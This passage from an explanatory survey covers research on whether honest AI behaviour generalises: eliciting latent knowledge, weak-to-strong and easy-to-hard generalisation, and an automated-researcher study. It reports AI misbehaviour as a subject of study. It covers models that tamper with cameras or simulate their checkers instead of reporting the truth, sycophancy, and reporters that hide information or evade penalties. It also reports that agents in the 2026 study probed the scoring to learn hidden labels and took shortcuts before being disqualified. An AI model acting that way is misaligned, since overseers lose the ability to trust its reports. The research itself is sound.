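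Another commenter imagined that techniques for making simple AI systems truthful might stop working once the systems became smart, much as techniques for keeping small children honest stop working when the children grow up. The commenter could also imagine the techniques continuing to work well past human level.

### Rewarding good research habits

Some answers are too hard to check because doing so would take months of research. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) proposes training AI agents to investigate such questions well. Graders who can recognise good research would score how an agent changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They could do this without knowing the right answer.

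To keep graders from just rewarding answers they already agree with, Clymer would give them topics on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions. When the developers faced an important decision, such as whether to release a new model, they would have the agents research and debate it and then give a combined answer. Clymer's standard is that the agents should reach better conclusions than people would without them, even if the agents are sometimes wrong.

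He also suggests a test with known answers. Developers could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data and see whether the agents could forecast later events or make the main discoveries of those years. Success would be good evidence that the agents can do research, but weaker evidence that they report their findings accurately when the findings are unwelcome or nobody can check them.

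Clymer acknowledges that an agent might learn more than any person about the effects of a minimum wage and then tell politicians what they want to hear. That would be consistent with its training, which taught it to make its reasoning look reasonable to people. He thinks it plausible that models will be extremely sycophantic by default, flattering people and agreeing with them. Graders may also have biases they don't notice. For example, a conservative with no firm view on the minimum wage may still favour arguments for small government. Clymer accepts some bias of this kind, as long as the agents still reach better conclusions than people would.

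Clymer thinks the method's main weakness is that it fails if the agents have seriously wrong goals, such as getting the highest possible score. Agents must start out making a mostly sincere effort to do their job, and must continue to do so as the work gets harder. He suggests they could monitor one another and correct any that began to drift. But he says developers still need research advances to rule out seriously wrong goals before they can be confident in the agents' conclusions. His proposal therefore depends on other research to show that an agent will behave the same way on hard questions as on checkable ones.

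Several commenters doubted that developers could establish this. One pointed out that any agent trained to look sincere will look sincere, whatever its goals. Another argued that developers would have to hide a great deal from an agent to keep it from telling original research apart from work that people know how to evaluate. That might make it useless for many kinds of research.

Clymer replied that people also have mixed motives, yet human institutions often correct their own failures over time. He expected developers could make AI agents considerably more reliable than people typically are. A critic answered that we have long experience with how people's goals change, such as when a lawyer decides to become a monk, but very little with how an AI's goals might change.

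## Why might a model learn to say what its checkers would believe instead of what is true?

On questions that its checkers judge correctly, a model gets as much reward for predicting their conclusions as for reporting what it takes to be true. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train a model to report what it knows when the checkers would be wrong. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means that the knowledge affects what the model does but doesn't appear in anything people can observe. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case.

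### The diamond in the vault

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many devices, and people watch the room through a camera. The AI has learned to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it chooses what to do in four steps:

1. It considers a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts the video that would result.
3. A second model, trained on people's judgements of such videos, scores how good the prediction looks.
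4. The AI repeats this for many sequences and carries out the one with the highest score.

People can score a plan without following its actions, which may be far too complicated for them. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can score as well as one that stops the thief. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object scored well because of the same weakness.

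If the video will show a diamond only because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the AI's calculations must account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer people's questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

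People can't reliably label the outcomes of plans they don't understand, so the developers train the reporter on simpler cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One is the honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It puts the AI's picture of the situation into human terms. For instance, the AI may track what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The honest reporter finds the diamond's coordinates and names the place they correspond to.

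The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer, without using what the AI knows about the diamond. When a plan fools the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, while the honest reporter answers that it is gone. If people then used the simulator's answers to choose plans, they would again be rewarding the AI for fooling the camera.

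Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that people label the training cases correctly. If people make predictable mistakes, training actively favours the human simulator. For example, if an optical illusion leads people to mislabel 100 of 10,000 training videos, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the honest reporter matches only 9,900.

Christiano writes in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* that a model could learn to tell people what they want to hear without any long-term planning or understanding of how its training works. He expects simple forms of this to appear well before models that deceive people in pursuit of a hidden goal.

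### An endgame that amateurs misjudge

Suppose an amateur labels chess endgames for a model that can already play them perfectly. In each position, White is to move and Black has only a king. The model has to answer whether White wins or draws with best play.

| White's pieces | True result | Amateur's label | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen | Win | Win | Win | Win |
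| King and rook | Win | Win | Win | Win |
| King and bishop | Draw | Draw | Draw | Draw |
| King, bishop and edge pawn, with Black's king in the pawn's promotion corner and the bishop on the wrong colour | Draw | Win | Draw | Win |

In the last position, the bishop can never attack the corner square, because a bishop stays on squares of one colour. White can't drive the black king out, so the pawn can't promote. An amateur who doesn't know this sees an extra bishop and pawn and calls the position a win.

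If the amateur labels only the first three positions, both policies get full marks, so the reward favors neither. If the amateur labels all four, the human simulator scores four and the honest reporter scores three.

If the labels come from a tablebase instead, the honest reporter gets all four right, and a model that imitates the amateur gets three. Under the quadratic score from the previous section, a model that gives White a 95 percent chance of winning the last position earns about 0.10, while one that gives White a 5 percent chance earns nearly 1. This is an improvement, because a model that imitates amateurs now loses reward wherever they misjudge an endgame in the training set.

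But the model could also learn to report what the best available checking tool would output. For positions with up to seven pieces, that tool is the tablebase, so this policy always gives the right answer. For a middlegame with 28 pieces, the best tool might be Stockfish searching twenty half-moves ahead, and the policy would predict Stockfish's evaluation, including its mistakes. In the Magnus Carlsen position that Martin and colleagues studied, such a search favoured White on the original board and the other side on the mirrored one. A model with this policy would repeat both evaluations even if it had the information to identify the wrong one. Training on tablebase labels can't penalise the policy, because it departs from the truth only in positions that no tablebase covers.

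This policy may seem contrived, since it has to switch tools depending on the number of pieces. It becomes much more natural if the developer also trains the model on Stockfish's evaluations of middlegames, because predicting Stockfish then earns full reward on middlegames too.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues develop their ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method for training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a human simulator. A counterexample therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

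One remedy is to use stronger checkers, with more cameras, more time or help from other AI systems. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is guarding it. Better labels have a similar problem, because a model trained on the verdicts of better-equipped checkers can learn to predict those verdicts, and will then be wrong wherever those checkers would be. Stronger checkers still reduce the damage. If they could judge every plan the AI might find, the simulator and the honest reporter would give the same answers about every plan.

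Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translating what the AI knows is simpler than modelling a person. Whether this works depends on how closely the AI's concepts match people's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the longer report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the AI thinks about the vault in terms that no person uses, the translation may be extremely complicated. Modelling how a person interprets a video is no harder than before, so the penalty may favour the simulator. A penalty for slow reporters fails in the same way if translating takes longer than imitating a person's quick judgement.

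A third idea is to ask related questions and penalise contradictions. For example, a reporter would be penalised for answering both that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the pedestal is empty. But someone fooled by a camera can still have consistent beliefs about the room, and a simulator that copies all those beliefs will pass. Consistency checks work better against a simulator of people who contradict themselves, such as an amateur who would judge a chess position differently if somebody rotated the board.

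The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to several of the winning ideas.

One winning proposal would have required the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, a series of robbers might each raise a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond. The first takes a second, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second. If the tenth is the first to finish between two camera frames, a person watching the video notices every attempt but that one. The human simulator therefore switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" between the ninth and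 tenth attempts, although almost nothing has changed in the room. The honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about both.

A developer could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal state changes only a little. But this would also penalise an honest reporter if the AI stored its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but reverses that sentence's meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would change a lot.

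Another group of proposals would reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. Honest answers contain information about hidden events, which might help the second AI guess the first one's internal state. The human simulator's answers contain only what a person could infer from the video. But a dishonest reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Short answers and consistency checks make this harder, but it might still be possible with questions that have little connection to anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave these proposals prizes because it considered this an additional pessimistic assumption about the world.

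Similar reasoning applies to a penalty ARC had itself suggested for reporters that work with many AIs. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work just as well with a different AI, while an honest reporter translates for one particular AI. A simulator could avoid the penalty by testing whether it is attached to the original AI and giving inconsistent answers if it isn't.

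### What can training on feedback guarantee?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which facts affect which others, what the model can observe when it answers, and what its reward depends on. They call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable one.

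The quadratic score gives a model a reason to be honest when somebody will score its answer. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires something more, because the model has to stay honest when no reward depends on its answer. They prove three main results:

- **Honesty and truthfulness can coincide.** If a model has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough to use it, then it is honest exactly when it is truthful. Correct labels therefore do reward honesty during training.
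- **Predictable mistakes produce simulators.** If the checker makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that maximises its reward in all circumstances will simulate the checker.
- **Perfect labels are not enough.** If the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator.

To illustrate the last result, they describe a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every label is right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in code designed to mislead. The model may learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. Both policies earn full reward until the model is given the misleading code.

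The result depends on the assumption that the training method does not distinguish between models that earn the maximum reward in training. The honest reporter and the simulator both earn the maximum, so the method may produce either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point informally, saying that the AI would choose between them for inscrutable reasons, or as if by flipping a coin.

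Among policies that earn the same reward, real training methods make some easier to learn than others, because of the network's design, its earlier training and the way the algorithm adjusts it. A strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour could therefore avoid the theorem's limit if it happened to make honest reporters easier to learn than equally rewarded simulators, though Friedl and colleagues' abstract describes the limit as applying to every such strategy. The theorem also gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with training that produces a simulator half the time or once in a million runs.

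The result about predictable mistakes is stronger because it applies to every model that fully maximises its reward, though real models fall short of that. If the checker makes a predictable mistake on one training question in 1,000, an honest reporter loses only 0.1 percent of the available reward, and training may stop before the model learns to repeat the checker's mistake.

Several of the other assumptions make the developers' task easier. The model and the people think in terms of the same facts, so translating between their concepts is not difficult. The model is never mistaken about what it observes, and the checker reasons from a correct understanding of how the world works. The impossibility result holds even under these assumptions, so unfamiliar concepts can't be the only source of the problem. However, the theory covers only questions about the value of a single variable, such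 as whether the sun was shining. The first two results also assume that the model's answer affects nothing except its reward, which would not be true of an AI whose advice people follow.

Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers try interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as a source of feedback, though they don't propose a solution. A developer who could see how a model arrived at an answer might be able to tell an honest reporter from a simulator even when both gave the same answer.

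### Christiano's proposed experiment

Christiano suggested a way to study generalisation with the models of 2021. GPT-3 was trained to predict both English and French text, so it had learned a good deal about what French sentences mean. Suppose its checkers speak only English. They can look up French grammar in a textbook and words in a dictionary, but can't judge a sentence's tone. They train the model to answer questions about grammar and definitions, then ask it whether the writer of a French sentence seems angry or sad.

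In the experiment, bilingual people would act as these checkers. They would supply answers only about grammar and definitions during training, then assess the model's answers about tone afterwards. To avoid mistaking errors on hard questions for dishonesty, Christiano recommended comparing two models on the same kind of question, only one of which had been trained on it. Researchers could also train on simple sentences and test on college-level ones, or train on German and Spanish and test on French.

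He wanted to use only three to five categories of question, although models usually generalise better from thousands. He argued that the real problem involves only a few big jumps in difficulty. People can answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought, and some only after a very thorough analysis, but there are others they never get right. Developers would train a model on the first three kinds and have to rely on it to generalise to the fourth.

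Christiano guessed that training a model on questions about grammar and definitions would not be enough to make it answer well about tone. He thought the training much more likely to work if checkers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about how the writer feels, and that an answer citing a particular word as a sign of sadness is at least the right kind of answer. This training would leave models that either told the truth or bluffed convincingly. Since the model would have to be truthful about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 percent.

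The sceptical commenter from the previous section put the chance of a negative result above 80 percent. He expected training for plausibility to make the remaining errors harder to spot without removing them. A completely honest model would pass the plausibility checks, but so would a coherent model that was often wrong, and every model in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under many different checks takes a lot of work. Each new check would rule out more ways of being wrong, until the truth might be the easiest way to pass them all.

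They also disagreed about what existing evidence showed. The commenter pointed to cases in which developers had rewarded plausible outputs and got plausible but incorrect ones. Christiano answered that nobody had tried very hard. For instance, developers could have asked several questions about the same text and checked whether the answers agreed. Christiano and the commenter agreed that a failed experiment would count against relying on generalisation but not against using AI to help people check difficult work.

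Another commenter worried that the results would be hard to interpret, because training on correct answers might teach the model more about tone, or about what people mean by "tone", instead of just getting it to report what it already knew. Christiano said he would tentatively call it a negative result if a model gave coherent but wrong answers 17 percent of the time after training for plausibility alone, and 10 percent of the time after training on correct answers. But he would want to see whether the gap closed as models grew.

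He had doubts about the French experiment. The web contains many honest explanations of French sentences and few convincing bluffs about them, so a language model might answer honestly just because honest explanations are more familiar. That wouldn't help with questions no person has answered. He suggested instead training a model to play Go and answer some kinds of questions about it, then asking it other kinds, such as whether a group of stones is safe from capture. He also didn't expect models like GPT-3 to become human simulators. If they failed, he thought the cause would probably be more ordinary. If they succeeded, fear of human simulators would become the main remaining reason for pessimism.

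### Is the truth easier to learn than people's mistakes?

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce an honest reporter, because the vault AI already has to work out what is happening in order to predict the video. A human simulator would also need a model of how people get things wrong. Christiano also expected honest reports to generalise better than good decisions, for which there is no single procedure.

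This argument is strongest for an AI that has learned little about people. A chess engine trained only on games against itself has had no reason to learn which endgames amateurs misjudge. It would have to learn this from the labels to imitate an amateur, but it already has much of what it needs to give the true result. As Christiano noted in the comments on his proposal, a language model has already learned to predict what people write, so a good deal of the human simulator exists before anyone trains the model to answer questions. Reporting the common human view may then be at least as easy for the model as reporting its own.

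In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that models can keep a usable record of the truth while stating something else. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used linear probes, simple formulas that predict a fact from the activity inside a network. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, and worked especially well in the network's middle layers.

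This supports the premise that the model contains knowledge its answers don't reflect, and suggests that the truth can be fairly easy to extract. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training would produce, because Mallen and colleagues deliberately trained the errors into their models and tied them to a keyword. They could also check the probes against known answers. Where nobody knows the answer, a probe is ambiguous in the same way as the reporter, because it might be detecting what a well-informed person would believe instead of what is true.

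A more direct test would be to train a model only on questions its checkers judge correctly, then test it on questions they predictably get wrong. In chess, researchers could train it on endgames that amateurs judge correctly and test it on positions like the one with the wrong bishop. They could run the experiment twice, starting once with an engine that has only played itself and once with a language model that has read a lot of amateur commentary. If only the language model became a human simulator, that would suggest that familiarity with people's mistakes is the cause.

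Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how often each policy emerges, which the impossibility theorem leaves open. Researchers could also add mislabelled endgames a few at a time to find how many predictable mistakes turn an honest reporter into a simulator. To test whether a model has learned to predict the output of its checking tools, they could train it on labels from an engine's shallow search, using only positions where a much deeper search agrees, and then ask it about positions where the two searches disagree.

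## How much can a strong model learn from easy tasks or a weak teacher?

If developers train a model on tasks people can check and then rely on it for harder ones, both its ability and its honesty must carry over. The experiments in this section measure only whether a model's answers are right, so they are mainly evidence about ability.

Some researchers train a model on easy tasks with correct labels and test it on hard ones. If it does well, they call this easy-to-hard generalisation. This design most closely matches the proposal to reward truthful answers on tasks humans can check. Others train a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which makes mistakes on both easy and hard tasks. If the strong model outperforms its teacher, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation. The weak teacher stands in for people who label work they only partly understand.

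### Correct labels on easy tasks

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. It sorted the questions by difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. An easy word problem took two or three steps, and a hard one took six to eleven.

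They tested each model on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model gets 50 percent of hard questions right with no examples, 58 percent with easy examples and 60 percent with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80 percent of the gap.

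With Llama 2, an openly available language model, easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100 percent of the gap, but they recovered less when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college-level questions, eighth-grade science examples (for pupils of about 13) recovered 74 percent, and third-grade examples (for pupils of about 8) recovered 57 percent.

The model saw only about ten examples in its prompt, or 160 in the versions with further training. Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. A score of 100 percent means only that ten easy examples helped as much as ten hard ones, and the model may still get many hard questions wrong.

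Easy examples can even be the better choice. If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, a developer with a fixed budget will more often than not get better results on hard questions by buying easy labels. Easy labels also gave better results on the college-level questions when 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard ones were wrong.

A model can also learn to grade hard problems by training on easy ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained a reward model to score solutions to mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5, then used it on problems at levels 4 and 5 to reward another model in training or to rank attempted solutions. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reached 34.0 percent on a standard test after training with this reward. A model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5 percent when the reward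 model ranked 1,024 of its attempts at each problem. The test mixes easy and hard problems, so these figures don't measure how well the reward model judged the hard ones alone.

Chess puzzles gave a less encouraging result. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle consists of a position and the best line of play, and its rating rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. The researchers gave models the moves leading up to the position and trained them to output the first move of the solution. They trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested on puzzles rated above 2000. By the Elo formula, a person rated 1300 would solve about 2 percent of puzzles rated 2000.

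Training helped on puzzles somewhat harder than those in the training set, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as without the training, or slightly worse. Every label was correct, so label errors can't explain the lack of improvement. A science question may mostly require facts the model has read, whereas a hard puzzle requires looking many moves ahead, which training on easy puzzles doesn't reward. Burns and colleagues also point out that a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

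### Faulty labels from a weaker model

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used teachers that make mistakes. They worked in three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as the usual procedure in later work too:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
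3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance, called the ceiling, is an estimate of the best the student could do.

They then measured how far the student had moved from the teacher's level towards the ceiling:

performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the student 70 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent. The student has recovered 10 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 50 percent. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 100 percent.

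All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR from the teacher's labels alone | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rose | A confidence term |
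| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | PGR fell | Intermediate-sized models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | PGR stayed low | Reading unrated conversations first |

The language tasks were 22 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. For the chess puzzles, students were trained on the first move their teacher chose, whether or not it was right. Some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without this training.

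In reward modelling, the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred. A PGR of 10 percent means that if the teacher predicted 60 percent of choices correctly and the ceiling was 70 percent, the student would reach only 61 percent. This was the weakest of the three results and probably the most relevant to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models. They did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

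### Recovering more of the gap

A student may know better than its teacher, but training on the teacher's labels pushes it to agree. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence term, which reinforces the student's own answer. In effect, the student learns from a mixture of the two:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict

The student's verdict is 1 if it leans towards "true" and 0 if it leans towards "false". The weight α starts at 0 and rises to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30 percent chance of being true, but the student leans towards "true". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training pushes the student towards "true".

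With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It helped little or did harm when the student was only slightly stronger than the teacher, or when larger models did worse on a task even with correct labels. This is unsurprising, because the term reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are correct. In a few cases, the gain also depended on setting the cutoff between "true" and "false" so that half of the student's answers were "true". That suited these tasks because the researchers had made half of the correct answers "true", but a developer may not know the right proportion for a new task.

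For chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models. The smallest model taught a larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. Accuracy kept rising as the student got larger, instead of levelling off. People might use a similar chain to supervise superhuman systems, by aligning a model slightly more capable than themselves and having it help to align the next. But the chain brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suspect that it worked in chess because chess was the only task where a wider gap between teacher and student lowered the PGR.

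In reward modelling, the student did better when the researchers first trained it to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without showing it people's ratings. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

### Errors that cancel out

A student can beat its teachers even if it starts with no knowledge of the task. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models from scratch on human games from Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the results, and learned to predict the next move. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

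Such a model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as the players in its training data would. Near 0, it always plays the most probable move. Suppose 40 percent of weak players find the right move in some position, and the other 60 percent are split evenly among a dozen different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 40 percent of the time. Near 0, it plays the right move every time, because choosing the most probable move is in effect a vote among the players, and each mistake gets only 5 percent.

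At temperatures near 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 0.95 points per game against one rated 1000. The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions, probably those where a blunder would decide the game. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model at a temperature of 1 can't beat its best teacher, because it only reproduces the teachers' average performance.

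The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the moves in its training games were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 players isn't just random mistakes. If most players miss the same deep plan, the vote won't recover it. The researchers caution that their models only remove errors, which is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

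### Ability the student already has

Unlike these chess models, the students in the weak-to-strong experiments had already learned a great deal from text, so the labels may mainly have shown them which abilities to use. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after full training on correct labels. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although a larger network should be able to copy any pattern more easily.

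The students' earlier training data might also have included the answers to some test questions. Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with images to check whether the effect depended on this. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labelled pictures for two models that had learned from unlabelled pictures.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
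| Smaller gap to the ceiling (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger gap to the ceiling (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so weak labels can draw out an ability that nobody demonstrated in the model's training data. A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate student. In the table, the student with the lower PGR was more accurate because it had a higher ceiling.

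### Errors the student copies

When a small teacher trained a much larger student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned to copy the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

A student tends to copy more of its teacher's mistakes when they are easier to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions, keeping the share of wrong labels the same but changing which ones were wrong. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but it barely improved on them when the mistakes came from a simpler model that it could imitate exactly.

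A more extreme test on language tasks added a sentence to each question that gave away the teacher's answer, such as "I think this is correct," so the student only had to repeat that answer. The average PGR fell from about 20 percent on the original tasks to 0.2 percent. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80 percent to about 5 percent.

Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic about human oversight. Large language models get a lot of training in predicting what people write but little in predicting a small model's mistakes, so a superhuman model with human teachers could more easily become a human simulator, which outputs what a person would say instead of its own best answer.

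### AI agents look for better methods

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later work that extends weak-to-strong training to areas such as image recognition and multi-step reasoning. The gap between teacher and student matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of the same size than with a teacher of 1.5 billion. This is discouraging for people who hope to supervise models far more capable than themselves, although a teacher as large as its student is hardly weak.

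In April 2026, Anthropic published a much larger improvement found by AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem. The teacher and student were small open models that had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23 percent. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and they reached 97 percent within five days. Their work took a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

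The agents could submit answers to the test questions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR calculated from correct labels they couldn't see. Developers would have no such score on tasks nobody can check. The repeated scores let agents pick methods that happened to suit the test. An agent could also cheat by changing its answer to a single question and seeing whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

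The agents found other shortcuts on mathematics and programming tasks. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

For a better test, the researchers applied two methods from the chat task to tasks the agents had not used to develop them, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on programming. The programming result was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method reached 75 percent on mathematics but made performance worse on programming, because it relied on the student's initial judgements, which were much poorer for code.

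The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, but it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 78 percent on the original task. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by checking whether the untrained student gives the same verdict when the prompt changes. Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, and that the model might have done better if they had let it reason first.

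If the 97 percent holds up, the student already had nearly all the ability it needed, and some method could draw that ability out without giving the student correct labels. But the agents found that method using scores based on correct labels. The failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that a method chosen this way may not work on another model, and on a task nobody can check, developers would have no such score to tell whether it had worked.

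### Known answers and familiar skills

All of these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answers. Burns and colleagues compared methods against correct labels while developing them, although they held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that for a task people can't judge, developers would have to predict how well a model generalises because they could not measure it. Existing results are a poor basis for such predictions. Nobody has fully explained why weak labels worked so much better on language tasks than in reward modelling, a question that Burns and colleagues list as open.

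The tasks also involve skills that people already have and have written about. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions before. GPT-4's training data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the student models had probably seen much better chess than their weakest teachers could play. A superhuman model might learn some of its abilities through trial and error, with no human examples, and those may be harder to draw out. The image experiment is some evidence that such abilities can be drawn out, but people are already good at naming the object in a picture.

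Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test of the analogy, using people instead of weak models as teachers. People might label tasks outside their expertise, or third graders might supervise the strongest models available. The children would make human mistakes, which a language model may be able to predict, and adults would still know the right answers.

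## Does honesty in particular carry over to questions nobody checked?

A model that has the ability to answer a hard question may still not report what it knows. Several experiments since 2023 have trained models to be truthful or honest in one setting and tested them in another. Three questions help in judging what each one says about the proposal:

- **Did the model know the truth?** If it didn't, a false answer was a mistake, and more honesty would not have prevented it.
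- **Was the test harder than the training, or only about something else?** The proposal needs honesty to reach questions that are too hard for people, and a change of subject from cars to cookery doesn't test that.
- **Could the model tell which answers somebody would check?** If so, it might be honest only about those.

The researchers needed right answers to score the results, so none of these experiments uses questions that nobody can answer. Most imitate such questions by keeping the right answers out of training.

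### From ordinary instructions to common misconceptions

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that pick the better of two responses to an instruction. They put together 69 pairs of datasets, trained a model on the first in each pair and tested it on the second. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, which is very weak by today's standards.

A model may do badly on the second dataset because it lacks the knowledge or because the training failed to draw that knowledge out. To separate the two, the researchers also trained the model directly on up to 650 examples of the second kind and took the resulting accuracy as a measure of what it was capable of. They then calculated:

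elicitation = accuracy after training on the first dataset / capability

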